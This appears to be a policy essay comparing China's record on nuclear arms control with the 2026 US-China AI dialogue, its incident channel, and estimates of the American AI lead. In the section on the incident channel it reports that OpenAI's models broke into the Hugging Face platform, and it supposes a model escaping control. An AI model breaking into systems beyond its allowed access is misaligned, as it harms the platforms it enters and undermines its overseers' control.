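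Coe and Vaynman found support for the theory in data on how the superpowers reacted when countries refused to join the NPT or broke its rules. They conclude that the treaty and its enforcement substantially reduced the spread of nuclear weapons. The historian Leopoldo Nuti disputes their explanation of the treaty's origins in a set of reviews introduced by Maddux (2017), *Article Review Forum 68*. Nuti thinks the Soviet Union cared mainly about West Germany, and that approaching nuclear parity forced both superpowers to stabilise Europe. A Soviet diplomat said at the time that an Indian or Pakistani bomb would cause no serious international tension, and Moscow refrained from criticising India's first test in 1974. If Nuti is right, the NPT is further evidence for the parity hypothesis, because the superpowers cooperated against other countries once each could destroy the other.

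The theory also implies that the regime will weaken if the leading powers start competing for clients again. *Proliferation and the Logic of the Nuclear Market* similarly predicts that countries selling nuclear technology find it harder to act as a cartel when great powers are rivals. The Quincy Institute's *Prospects and Problems for Reinvigorating Superpower Nuclear Cooperation* argues that the regime has already begun to weaken and that the United States and Russia should bring China into the arrangement. In May 2026 the NPT review conference ended without an agreed document for the third time in a row, but BASIC, a research organisation, blames much of that failure on a dispute over Iran's nuclear programme.

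### Joining in 1992 and 1996

China refused to join the NPT in 1968, although the treaty would have let it keep its nuclear weapons. Ten years later its state news agency was still calling the treaty a Soviet-American conspiracy. China had presented its own bomb as a blow against monopoly on behalf of all "peace-loving countries", so it could hardly endorse a treaty that barred most of them from building one.

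Chinese policy changed under Deng Xiaoping, who from the late 1970s put economic growth first and wanted calm relations abroad. China declared in 1981 that it did not encourage the spread of nuclear weapons, and joined the International Atomic Energy Agency in 1984. The killings at Tiananmen in 1989 left the government isolated. In June 1991 France, the other recognised nuclear power outside the NPT, said that it would join, and China announced in August that it would do the same. Membership obliged China to stop helping other countries build nuclear weapons. American officials believed that it had given such help to Pakistan.

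A complete test ban was more demanding for China because it would restrict China's own weapons. China carried out its last announced test on 29 July 1996 and suspended testing the next day. According to Our China Story's *Chinese government suspended nuclear testing*, the government said it was responding to the wishes of non-nuclear countries and promoting disarmament. It also said that it had built an effective force for self-defence after more than thirty years of effort. China signed the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty that September.

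According to *Chinese nuclear weapons, 2026* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2026), China's tests in the 1990s helped it develop a smaller warhead, which now arms its DF-31 family of long-range missiles. But China had conducted only 45 tests in total, compared with more than 1,000 by the United States. By signing the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, it accepted a permanent disadvantage in test data, which a country needs to design new warheads without explosions. Neither China nor the United States has ratified the treaty, which is still not in force.

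In February 2026 DiNanno, the American arms control official, accused China of secretly conducting a small nuclear explosion on 22 June 2020 and of preparing larger ones. China called the accusation groundless. The test ban treaty's monitoring network had detected two small seismic events near the Chinese test site that day, but they were too weak for it to identify their cause. A Norwegian monitoring institute could not rule out an earthquake. Satellite images show new tunnels and buildings at the site. These would be useful for testing, but they do not prove that China has tested or will.

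### Why China refuses limits on its forces

China has about 620 warheads, and the American stockpile is about 3,700. *World nuclear forces* (Kristensen and Korda, 2026) puts the Russian stockpile at perhaps 4,400, a little below the American military's estimate of 4,600. Beijing argues that the two countries with the largest arsenals must reduce theirs first.

China has repeatedly changed its position on how far the superpowers must disarm before it joins them. In 1982 it said that it would join once they had stopped testing, making and deploying nuclear weapons and had cut their arsenals by half. In 1988 it asked for further "drastic reductions". By 1995 it also wanted them to give up missile defences and short-range nuclear weapons, and to promise never to use nuclear weapons first. Since the 2000s it has said only that it will join when conditions are ripe. Russia's arsenal has shrunk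 by more than four-fifths from its Soviet peak in the 1980s. Britain and France, which also have small arsenals, made cuts without setting such conditions.

This record suggests that Beijing uses the argument partly to put off a decision, but the underlying problem is real. Zhao (2020), in *Practical Ways to Promote U.S.-China Arms Control Cooperation*, points out that China could accept equal numbers but the United States could not. The alternatives leave China inferior. The figures below show the results of applying three possible formulas to the present stockpiles.

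| Formula | American warheads | Chinese warheads | Likely objection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freeze at present levels | 3,700 | 620 | China stays at a sixth of American strength |
| Each side cuts by a third | about 2,470 | about 410 | China keeps the same ratio and has fewer weapons to survive an attack |
| Equal cap of 1,500 | 1,500 | up to 1,500 | The United States scraps 2,200 while China may add 880 |

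The ratio matters less to Chinese planners than the number of weapons they could still fire after an American attack. If an attack destroyed nine-tenths of China's warheads, an arsenal of 620 would be reduced to 62 and one of 410 to 41, fewer than the 44 long-range interceptors the United States had on its own territory in 2018. The comparison makes the defence look stronger than it is, because interceptors often miss and many Chinese warheads are for regional targets, but it still shows why Zhao expects no agreement that covers only nuclear weapons. Golden Dome, the much larger missile defence the United States now plans, makes the problem worse for China.

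Zhao also reports that Chinese experts doubt inspections would catch cheating by a technologically superior rival and worry that inspectors would spy. Secrecy has long protected China's small force by making it harder to target. Coe and Vaynman's trade-off between transparency and security is therefore especially severe for China, although it may be easing. Zhao argues that as China gains more mobile missiles, their survival depends less on hiding how many there are.

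China also has reason to expect better terms if it waits. The Pentagon expects it to have more than 1,000 warheads by 2030. President Trump went further in October 2025, saying that China would be equal in five years (quoted in Schneider, *The 2025 Pentagon Assessment of Chinese Nuclear Weapons Capabilities*, 2026). Kristensen and colleagues find no evidence for his claim. Even 1,000 warheads would be about a quarter of the US or Russian stockpile, according to SIPRI's *Increasing focus on nuclear weapons amid heightened escalation risks* (2026). The Pentagon also reports that Chinese production has slowed.

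China has already passed both the United States and Russia in the number of launchers for land-based intercontinental missiles. Zhao suggested a single ceiling on long-range and medium-range launchers combined, because the three countries' totals were already similar. Soviet-American limits also began with launchers, the measure on which Moscow caught up first.

### One round of talks

The United States began proposing a nuclear dialogue with China in the 2000s. The two presidents agreed in April 2006 to start one, but China did not follow through. Officials from the two countries held consultations on arms control in November 2023. China suspended the talks in July 2024 in protest at American arms sales to Taiwan, and the two sides have not held a second round.

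The suspension resembles the breaks in military contacts and may have had little to do with the nuclear balance. China still notified the United States in September 2024 before firing an intercontinental missile into the Pacific, and that November the two presidents agreed that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. China has also had an agreement with Russia on missile launch notices since 2009, when Russia's arsenal was many times larger than China's. Having fewer warheads evidently does not prevent China from making risk-reduction agreements.

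The expiry of New START in February 2026 did not change China's position, and it still refuses three-way talks on reductions.

### Capability or standing

China may join a nuclear agreement only when joining would no longer stop it from acquiring a capability it lacks, or it may join for standing and diplomatic gain. Its main choices give some support to both explanations.

| Agreement | China's position at the time | What joining would have cost | China's choice |
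|---|---|---|---|
| Partial test ban, 1963 | Preparing its first test | A much harder route to the bomb | Refused |
| NPT, 1968 | Had tested atomic and hydrogen bombs | Freedom to help other countries build the bomb | Refused until 1992 |
| Comprehensive test ban, 1996 | Had just finished a series of tests | Warhead designs that need further tests | Signed but did not ratify |
| Wider INF Treaty, 2007 | Building many medium-range missiles | Most of its missile force | Refused |
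| Three-way nuclear limits since 2019 | Far behind in warheads | Further growth, under a freeze | Refused |

The need for capability explains why China refused to sign the Partial Test Ban Treaty in 1963, defying most of the world to keep its programme going. It also explains why China's testing moratorium began the day after its last test in 1996. But it cannot explain why China stayed outside the NPT for 24 years, since the treaty would have let it keep its arsenal. The wish for standing better explains why China joined in 1992, when it was isolated and France was about to join, which would have left China the only recognised nuclear-weapon state outside the treaty. That wish also helps to explain why China gave up testing in 1996, when more tests would have been useful.

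Most plausibly, China signs only after it has the capability it needs, and then times its signature for diplomatic gain. This explanation fits the five cases partly because it draws on both motives, and five cases are too few to test it. Deng's reforms also came between the early refusals and the later signatures, so domestic change of the kind Vaynman emphasises could explain much of the difference.

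The two motives lead to different predictions about a technology in which China nears the United States. If capability matters most, China will reject limits while it is behind and become more willing to accept them as it catches up, as the Soviet Union did between 1964 and 1968. But taking the lead would not necessarily make it even more willing. China went well ahead in land-based medium-range missiles and showed no interest in banning them. If it led, it would more probably favour rules that restrained the countries behind it without limiting its own capability, as the NPT does. A nuclear force can be large enough to deter an attack, and by 1996 China considered its own force effective. But if each advance in a technology such as AI brings new uses, Beijing may never decide that it has enough.

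If China cares most about its international standing, it might accept limits even while behind, provided that many other countries wanted them and refusing would isolate it. Once ahead, it would want to write the rules and take credit for them. It might also care less about foreign approval as it grew stronger.

Anti-satellite weapons are a recent comparison. In 2020 Zhao thought that China was losing interest in those that leave debris in orbit, because it increasingly depended on its own satellites, and he proposed a joint halt to testing. In April 2022 the United States promised to stop destructive tests of anti-satellite weapons. That December China voted against a United Nations resolution calling on other countries to do the same. Reluctance to follow an American initiative might explain the vote. A lack of basic capability does not, since China had shown in 2007 that it could destroy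 a satellite.

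## The US-China talks on AI, 2023 to 2026

American and Chinese officials held their first formal talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. The talks lapsed when Donald Trump returned to the presidency, and the two governments resumed them in 2026. They have since agreed to hold a dialogue and to set up a channel for AI incidents. According to Scott Bessent, the Treasury secretary, their presidents also agreed that humans must take part in major military decisions. None of these steps limits what either country can build, which may be why China has accepted them while still refusing nuclear limits.

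### From Bletchley to Lima

In November 2023 Britain hosted a summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park. The United States and China were among 28 countries that signed its declaration, which warned that the most advanced models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm" but imposed no duties. Two weeks later President Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in California and agreed that their governments would hold their own talks on AI.

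The delegations that met in Geneva in May 2024 were badly matched. According to Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, the United States sent technical experts, led by Tarun Chhabra of the White House and Seth Center of the State Department, while China sent political and foreign policy officials. Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* suggests that the Americans treated the meeting as a specialised channel for managing AI risks, while the Chinese saw it more as a way to steady the whole relationship, as climate talks had once done. The Chinese also used it to object to American restrictions on their AI industry. Sandia National Laboratories' *Challenges and Opportunities for US China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2025) describes the results as modest.

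Biden and Xi made a more definite commitment in Lima on 16 November 2024, when they affirmed that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. Both governments published the commitment. As late as mid-2026, Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* called it the only concrete understanding on AI between the two countries. It required little sacrifice, since neither government had shown any wish to give that decision to a machine. Outsiders cannot check whether either government is keeping it.

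### How the talks stopped and started again

The Geneva channel did not continue after the American government changed in January 2025. Asia Society attributes this mainly to how Washington had staffed it. According to *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026), a Los Angeles Times report, a former Biden administration official recalled urging Trump's incoming team to continue the dialogue but found them "far more laissez-faire" and not very interested.

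American officials regained interest in the spring of 2026, after Anthropic introduced Mythos, a model that could find serious security flaws in widely used software. Banks had to make urgent repairs. Officials told the newspaper that alarm in both capitals had led to quiet discussions about an emergency channel before Trump's visit to Beijing that May.

At the Beijing summit the two governments agreed to begin official talks on AI. Bessent said they would draw up a protocol on best practices to keep the most powerful models away from "nonstate actors", such as criminals and terrorists. He told CNBC on 14 May that such discussions were possible "because we are in the lead", and that he did not think they would be held if China were "this far ahead of us" (*U.S. can hold AI talks with China*, 2026).

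Bessent claimed that the United States could hold talks because it was ahead, presumably because it could discuss safety without fearing that it would fall behind. Lawder reported that, in the same interview, Bessent also said the American lead explained Beijing's interest in guardrails. Bessent offered no evidence about Chinese motives, and Chinese officials have not given weakness as their reason for talking. He also wanted to put American best practices and "U.S. values" into the models and then spread them to the world, which would be much harder if the United States were behind.

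He did not seem to expect the lead to disappear soon. In the same interview he predicted a "step-function jump" in the next models from Google and OpenAI.

### New York and Washington in September

Bessent's emphasis had changed somewhat by 16 September, when he gave Axios a statement about the coming talks. He still began by saying the United States led in AI, but he now wanted to discuss "avoiding shared risks" and to keep the two countries' systems from splitting apart (Curi and Caputo, *Scoop*, 2026). He expected the talks to cover closed models as well as open-weight ones, which anyone can download and run.

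In New York on 20 September, Bessent and Jamieson Greer, the US trade representative, met Vice-Premier He Lifeng, who also leads China's trade negotiations. Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) devoted one sentence to AI, at the end of a report on trade. China's commerce ministry later called the meeting the first AI dialogue under the two countries' economic and trade consultations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Responsibility for the AI talks had moved from diplomats and security officials to the people who negotiate tariffs and rare earths. They have more authority than the Geneva delegations had, but a trade dispute can now more easily disrupt the AI talks.

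Bessent said that the United States had proposed a system for the two countries to notify each other of AI incidents that affected national security. Trump was less enthusiastic about new safeguards. On the morning of the Washington summit, 24 September, he wrote that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is", that China felt the same, and that "our guardrail is the DOJ" (the Department of Justice). Hours later Xi, standing beside him, said that the two countries had a responsibility to keep AI "always under human control". Roytburg (2026), in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*, contrasts the two positions and notes that Xi's words echoed those of speakers at the UN Security Council the day before.

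Trump and Xi disagreed less than it sounded. Xi did not propose a specific limit, and ten days earlier his foreign ministry had rejected American AI companies' calls to slow development and warned against "fear-mongering". So Trump had some basis for saying that China wanted to leave things alone, if he meant the pace of development. According to The Straits Times, Trump himself resisted new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership.

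The summit produced the two agreements on AI. The governments also agreed to sign a separate memorandum on crisis communications between their armed forces, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026). The published statements do not connect the memorandum to the AI channel.

### The American and Chinese texts

Washington and Beijing each published its own account of what they had agreed. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (ChinaTechNews, 2026) quotes both, and the two accounts match almost line by line.

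| Point | American text | Chinese text |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the technology | "Super Intelligence", or SI | AI |
| Status of the dialogue | The countries have established it | The two sides agree to establish it |
| Subject | Risks and benefits | Risks and benefits |
| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
| Incident channel | Agreed, for "SI incidents" | Agreed, for "AI incidents" |

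The White House said the two sides had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name for AI in general. The Chinese government did not adopt the term in its own text. Its later account of the Shenzhen meeting uses the Chinese word for superintelligence only when summarizing Trump's remarks, and uses "AI" in Xi's. The difference is mostly branding, but it could cause trouble if the governments ever have to decide whether an accident with an ordinary AI system counts as an "SI incident".

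China also gives the dialogue a smaller place in its wider policy. On 28 September, a reporter asked the foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun whether talks with Washington were a sufficient framework for governing AI worldwide. He replied that the United Nations should be the main channel, according to Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026). He described the dialogue with the United States as part of a stable relationship based on "respect, fairness, and reciprocity". In July, China had launched its own World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization with 29 countries, none of them a major Western democracy.

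### What the incident channel leaves open

Neither text explains how the channel will work. In *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, Berkowitz (2026) pointed out that it was unclear which incidents would justify using the channel and what each side would have to tell the other. The 1988 agreement on missile launches, by contrast, specifies which launches must be reported, the minimum notice and what the message must contain.

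The threshold for an alert may be the hardest part to settle. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, an American platform for sharing AI models. If the channel covered only incidents that damaged the other country, Washington would not have had to report this one. If it covered any serious loss of control over an advanced model, Washington would have had to tell Beijing about a weakness at a leading American laboratory, perhaps before anyone had fixed it. A low threshold gives earlier warning but reveals more, and each government would be tempted to keep quiet about its worst failures.

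Staffing is another gap. Bessent and He lead the talks, but the texts do not name the offices that would send and receive alerts or require anyone to be on duty around the clock. Private companies build most of the leading models, so a government might learn of an accident late or not at all. Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment, a research institute, told ThePrint that the Chinese side was worried about whether the United States regulated its most advanced models enough. Singer thought both governments wanted to be able to manage a cross-border crisis.

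The texts also do not require the recipient of a message to respond. An American alert would be of little use if Chinese officials left it unanswered, as they did with the defence secretary's call after the balloon incident of 2023. The rules for the channel could, for example, require the recipient to acknowledge a message within an hour and name an expert who could discuss it.

Verification is harder still, because the two governments have no agreed way to check whether an alert is true or complete, or whether the other side has hidden an incident. A state could launch a cyberattack and report it as the work of a model that had escaped control. The recipient would then have to judge the claim from the technical evidence it could gather itself.

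### The Shenzhen meeting

Trump and Xi met for about an hour in Shenzhen on 19 November. Nine days earlier, Bessent had said the meeting would advance the new dialogue. He expected the two countries to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release.

It is unclear whether the exchange promised for November took place. Xinhua's Chinese-language account of the Shenzhen meeting does not mention the incident channel, a round of the AI dialogue or any separate session on AI. Bessent does not mention a separate session either in the Reuters report of his interview the next day. However, Xinhua names He Lifeng and Wang Yi, the foreign minister, among the Chinese officials present, and Bessent had also travelled to Shenzhen, so the heads of both AI delegations were in the city. Washington may regard the leaders' meeting itself as the promised exchange.

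Xi and Trump discussed AI, and Xi called for closer communication and coordination to guard against its risks and keep it under human control. The two sides agreed to write an action plan for their relationship as a whole, according to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026).

Trump sounded more favourable to safeguards than he had in September. News Made Clear's *Trump says he and Xi want to work together on AI safety* (2026) reports that he told Fox News that he and Xi both supported safety regulations and would work on reasonable ones. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports that he told NBC they had agreed on minimum guardrails without discussing what "minimum" meant. But Trump had told Asia-Pacific leaders that he opposed "globalist regulation" of AI. Neither government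 has published new rules.

### Humans in military decisions

On 20 November, Bessent described a more specific result to CNBC. He said Trump and Xi had reached an understanding that a person must be "involved" in "any military decisions that SI makes" and that AI must not act on its own in "major military actions". He called this one of the main achievements of the trip, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

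The Chinese account, unlike Bessent's, does not mention military decisions, though it includes Xi's general appeal for human control of AI. Bessent may still be right, because governments often leave things out of these summaries, and a promise about military decisions would be consistent with Xi's appeal. Xi may have agreed to it in conversation but not wanted to publish it, or Bessent may have given a military meaning to a broader remark. Still, the evidence for this promise is weaker than for the 2024 Lima statement, which both governments published, or for the September agreements, which the two governments described in nearly the same terms.

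Bessent's version is also vague. "Any military decisions" would include choosing a target for a single drone, while "major military actions" might cover only the start of a large operation. "Involved" could mean that an officer has studied the evidence and given the order, or only that someone did not press a cancel button. The distinction matters most for air defence and other systems that must react within seconds. Inspectors could not determine the human's role by examining the weapon, because the same hardware can run with or without a human decision.

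If the understanding is real, it goes well beyond the one reached in Lima because it covers conventional forces. Bessent said that it had "nothing to do with competition" between the two countries. His claim is plausible for a decision to start a war, which both leaders would want to make themselves. It is less plausible for faster battlefield decisions, where the side with better AI might gain an advantage by removing humans from the process and the other side might feel pressure to do the same.

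### Why chips stayed outside the AI agreements

The published agreements on AI do not mention export controls, although China wanted the United States to relax its limits on advanced chips. Roytburg lists this among Xi's main requests for the September summit. Bessent said in November that the H200, Nvidia's second-tier AI chip, was still the best chip Chinese companies could buy under licence, because Trump had taken a "very firm line".

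Neither government has said why it left chips out, but Bessent's explanation for the talks suggests one reason. If the United States can talk because it leads, it will be reluctant to secure an agreement by giving up the controls meant to protect that lead. The division of work within the American government suggests another. When a reporter asked Bessent in May about approvals for H200 sales, he replied that the Commerce Department, not the Treasury, made those decisions. He later played down differences between the two departments over chips.

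Leaving chips out probably made the first agreements easier, because negotiators could settle on a warning channel without first resolving the dispute with the most at stake. But the two subjects are barely separate, since the same officials discuss AI and trade at the same meetings. Brookings lists the link between the dialogue and the chip controls among the issues the two governments still have to address. At the Security Council in September, Pakistan, a founding member of China's new AI organisation, warned that safety measures must not become "instruments of denial of technology". If Beijing shares that suspicion, it may ask for chips in return for any agreement that requires it to do more than give warnings.

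On 16 November, the US Commerce Department announced further restrictions covering advanced chips in data centres outside China, where Chinese companies had been renting computing power. The rule took effect on 19 November, the day Trump met Xi in Shenzhen, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster.

The new restrictions added friction but did not spoil the meeting. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) reports that Xi met Trump at the airport, which he had not done for any foreign leader since taking power in 2012, and that the two briefly hugged. According to the Chinese account, Xi warned Trump about Taiwan but mentioned economic disputes only in general terms.

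China had suspended nuclear talks in 2024 over American arms sales to Taiwan, but it showed restraint this time, and several factors may explain why. It was hosting the Asia-Pacific summit and wanted to show that it could manage relations with Washington. A trade truce was due to expire on 10 January 2027, and the leaders expected to meet again in Miami in December. Bessent also said that Chinese companies had ordered few H200s because China was trying to build its own chips, though he thought those were "probably many years behind". If the November round of the AI dialogue was delayed, the chip rule may have been a cause, but there is no direct evidence of this.

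### What supporters and sceptics expect

Few specialists expected much from the talks at first. Paul Triolo, a consultant, said in July that a first meeting was "unlikely to solve any major problems". He thought the delegations might try to agree on basic terms, such as what counts as a frontier model (Washington Examiner, *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September*). After the Washington summit, Sarah Kreps of Cornell University told ABC News that both countries wanted to avoid a catastrophe but considered AI so important to their competition that it was "very difficult to take aggressive action together" (*Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026)).

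Supporters want the dialogue for more limited purposes. The Center for American Progress's *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026) proposed using it to define urgent safety concerns and share research. Samm Sacks of the research institute New America also expected limited results, but thought a channel for sharing observations and jointly monitoring incidents would be an important start.

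Regular talks can also help each government judge how advanced the other country's AI is. American officials who hear how Chinese laboratories test a model for dangerous abilities will learn something about which abilities those laboratories expect it to have. Better information could keep the rivals from misjudging each other's strength, an error Fearon describes. But the talks could also reveal a weakness or a method worth copying, so both sides will probably be careful about what they share. Coe and Vaynman found the same trade-off between transparency and security in weapons inspections, though a discussion of test methods reveals less than an inspection does.

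The dialogue may not last long enough to provide any of this. Wang Zichen, of a Beijing think tank, saw the planned meetings between lower-level officials and between the two militaries as an attempt to make stability more durable than the leaders' personal diplomacy could make it. But so far the AI talks depend largely on Bessent and He, and the earlier Geneva channel collapsed when the American officials responsible for it left.

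### Which reasons depend on the lead

Officials have given several reasons for cooperating on AI, and most of them would not disappear if China caught up.

| Reason | Who gave it | If the American lead disappeared |
|---|---|---|
| The United States can talk because it is ahead | Bessent, May | It would no longer apply |
| China wants guardrails because it is behind | Bessent, May | It would no longer apply |
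| Spread American practices and values | Bessent, May | Harder, since other countries could follow China instead |
| Keep powerful models from criminals and terrorists | Bessent, May | Stronger, since both countries would have such models |
| Prevent misunderstanding between the two systems | Bessent, November | About the same |
| Keep AI under human control | Xi, September and November | About the same |
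| Build a stable relationship based on respect and fairness | Chinese foreign ministry, September | It depends more on politics than on AI |

Bessent's shift from stressing the American lead to stressing shared risks may partly reflect his audiences. He made the first argument on CNBC, a financial news channel, and developed the second in a speech to the National Committee on US-China Relations. He has not given up the first argument, and in November he said on CNBC that American laboratories had to stay ahead because this was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models that attackers were using.

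His claim is hard to test because every official exchange has taken place while the United States was ahead. But a lead is not enough to bring about talks, since the United States was also ahead in 2025 and let the dialogue lapse. A new administration's lack of interest explains the lapse better than any change in relative capability.

Two explanations fit the 2026 revival of talks equally well. Mythos showed that an American company had moved further ahead, which could have made Beijing more eager to restrain the leader, as Bessent supposed. It also showed that advanced models could endanger banks and software everywhere, which gave both governments a reason to talk regardless of who had built it. Officials in Washington described this second motive to the Los Angeles Times. China had also signed the Bletchley declaration and gone to the Geneva talks long before Mythos existed, which suggests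 that it didn't need to fear a widening gap to take part.

A weaker power has accepted something like an incident channel before, when the Soviet Union agreed to the hotline in 1963. Both sides would find it harder to accept limits on AI itself. In September Trump cited American leadership as his reason for resisting new guardrails, so the lead that Bessent says made talks possible also makes Washington less willing to restrain itself.

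## The American lead in AI, how it could change and what race models predict

Estimates of the American lead in 2026 ranged from a few weeks to about eight months, mainly because they measured different things. Bessent's claim that the United States can talk because it leads is therefore stronger on some measures than on others.

### How large the lead is

The research group Epoch AI combines results from many tests into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. According to Epoch AI, every model at the top of the index since 2023 has been American, and Chinese models have trailed by an average of seven months, with the gap ranging from four to 14 months. Epoch AI also found that since January 2026 the best open-weight models have been about four months behind the best closed ones. The strongest open-weight models are mostly Chinese, so this suggests a somewhat smaller American lead,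 though this isn't a direct comparison of the two countries.

In April 2026 the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested DeepSeek V4 Pro, then the most capable Chinese model it had seen, in five fields including software, mathematics and cybersecurity. CAISI (2026) concluded that the model was about eight months behind the frontier. In June the Beijing company Z.ai released GLM-5.2. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found that overall it roughly matched an American model from six months earlier, and that in cyber skills it roughly matched one from four months earlier.

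Then on 16 July another Chinese company, Moonshot, announced Kimi K3. It beat the newest Anthropic and OpenAI models in one ranking of front-end coding (building the parts of a website that users see), according to Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026). Until then, American officials and executives had taken comfort in estimates that the US led by six to 12 months. Flanders-China's *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S* put the gap at "a matter of weeks". But *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), based on tests by the British and American government institutes, found K3's cyber skills significantly below those of the most recent frontier models.

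The gap in computing power is much larger than the gap in performance. Epoch AI estimates that training xAI's Grok 4 in 2025 took 5 × 10²⁶ operations and training Alibaba's Qwen3-Max took 1.5 × 10²⁵, though it labels its estimates for the largest models speculative. The American model used about 33 times as much computing power, yet the two scored about two points apart on the index. Epoch AI finds that the frontier has risen by 14 points a year, so two points is less than two months of progress.

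### Why the estimates disagree

The choice of test matters most. CAISI compared GLM-5.2 with Mythos Preview, the Anthropic model whose hacking skills had alarmed officials that spring:

| Test | Task | GLM-5.2 | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|
| OTIS AIME 2025 | School competition mathematics | 98.6 | 99.5 |
| GPQA Diamond | Graduate-level science questions | 91.4 | 92.9 |
| SWE-Bench Verified | Fixing faults in public software | 75.3 | 89.6 |
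| PortBench | Rewriting programs in another language | 41.7 | 80.1 |
| ExploitBench | Turning a software flaw into an attack | 21.4 | 57.2 |

The Chinese model scored under 2% lower on the science questions and 48% lower on PortBench. Both models score close to full marks on the easier tests, which leaves little room for a gap. PortBench is also private, so developers cannot have trained on its questions. Z.ai described GLM-5.2's coding ability as roughly between that of Anthropic's Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8, but CAISI found it well below the older Opus 4.6 on its own software test. The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* reported a similar difference between DeepSeek's account of V4 and the results of CAISI's private tests.

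The Next Web's *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* reported a Bloomberg Intelligence estimate of 6% for June 2026, down from an average of 10 to 15% over the previous year. In October, *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), in the state-run newspaper China Daily, put the gap at about 3%. The gap has probably narrowed, but a 3% difference on a test that the best models have nearly mastered could hide a large difference on harder work.

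Estimates also depend on whether they count models that a company has built but not released. *It seems to me that the gap between US and Chinese models*, a comment on an internet forum, put the gap at under two months for released models in spring 2026. Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 came out in April and scored slightly above Opus 4.6, which Anthropic had released in February. But Anthropic already had Mythos in February, and the commenter thought counting it would raise the gap to about six months. Neither government can easily measure the other's unreleased models, so each may misjudge the lead when deciding what to concede.

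Even a careful index has a wide margin of error. Epoch AI's confidence interval for one Qwen model from July 2025 ran from about 142 to 148 points. The frontier advances 14 points a year, so that range covers more than five months of progress, nearly as much as the average gap between the two countries.

All of these figures compare the best models. They do not measure how many people and companies use a country's AI, and a cheap, freely available model can be more widely used than a more capable one. K3 cost 40% less than Opus 4.8, and Moonshot planned to release it as an open-weight model.

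### What could narrow the lead

More efficient training could narrow the American lead. If reaching a given level of ability takes less computing power each year, a company with few chips can match last year's best models soon after rivals with more chips do. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* cites DeepSeek, which came close to OpenAI on some tests with a fraction of the training compute. On 23 November 2026, Z.ai released GLM-5.4, a model with 750 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training), and said a new design let it match models about three times as large. But American companies can use the same efficiency gains to train better models, so these gains narrow the lead only if they help developers with fewer chips more.

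Progress spreads among Chinese companies because they can study and build on one another's open-weight models. American companies can learn from these models too, but the best American models are closed, so Chinese companies share more than they receive. They partly make up for this through distillation, which means training a model on a more capable model's answers.

Distillation, which means training a model on another model's answers, is probably important. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic have been making it harder, and cites one person familiar with Z.ai's plans who said the two companies' safeguards had helped to delay Z.ai's next flagship, GLM-5.5. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation may also explain why K3 did well on popular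 tests but failed the hardest cyber tasks. A distilled model may learn what the answers contain without learning the skill needed for a new problem. Distillation can therefore bring a follower close to the leader, but it is a poor way to overtake, and it doesn't work on models that the leader keeps private.

Chinese chips could eventually end China's shortage of computing power, and their specifications are catching up with those of American chips. But Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* identifies two obstacles. American controls on chipmaking equipment make large-scale production expensive, and the software for Chinese chips is unreliable and poorly documented. Epoch AI expects Chinese developers to prefer Western chips, when they can get them, for at least the next few years.

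### What could widen it

Export controls work by making computing power scarce and expensive for Chinese companies. For years these companies got around the limits on imports by renting American chips abroad, but the rule of November 2026 restricts this. People familiar with Moonshot's plans told The Business Times that the company expected the time between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it lost all overseas computing. Z.ai had hoped to release GLM-5.5 by the end of 2026, but the rule could delay it until early 2027 or later. The Information's *Chinese AI Firms Confront Dire Future as U.S. Tightens Access to Chips* described the rule and the action against distillation as a combined squeeze.

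Slower releases would widen the average gap even if each new model were as close to the frontier as before. If a company is four months behind when it releases a model and releases one every six months, it falls ten months behind before the next release, and its average gap is seven months. With yearly releases, it falls 16 months behind, and the average is ten. Other Chinese companies would release models in some of those intervals, so the national gap would grow by less.

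The only evidence on the new rule so far is forecasts by unnamed people, and the delay to GLM-5.5 began before the rule took effect. Earlier controls did not prevent K3, but they may still have had a large effect, since nobody knows how good Chinese models would be with unlimited American chips. Over time, controls also give Chinese companies a reason to buy Chinese chips and improve their software, which would make later controls less effective.

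AI that speeds up AI research could widen the lead much further. A company with the best model could use it to write code and run experiments, build a better model sooner, and repeat the process. Anthropic estimated in September 2026 that its model Claude had led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August, up from under 1% in February. Google DeepMind said in October that it had seen no significant acceleration in its own progress, although AI wrote most of its production code. But in late November Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the lab's leaders, called AI's help in building its successors a major factor in the lab's recent gains.

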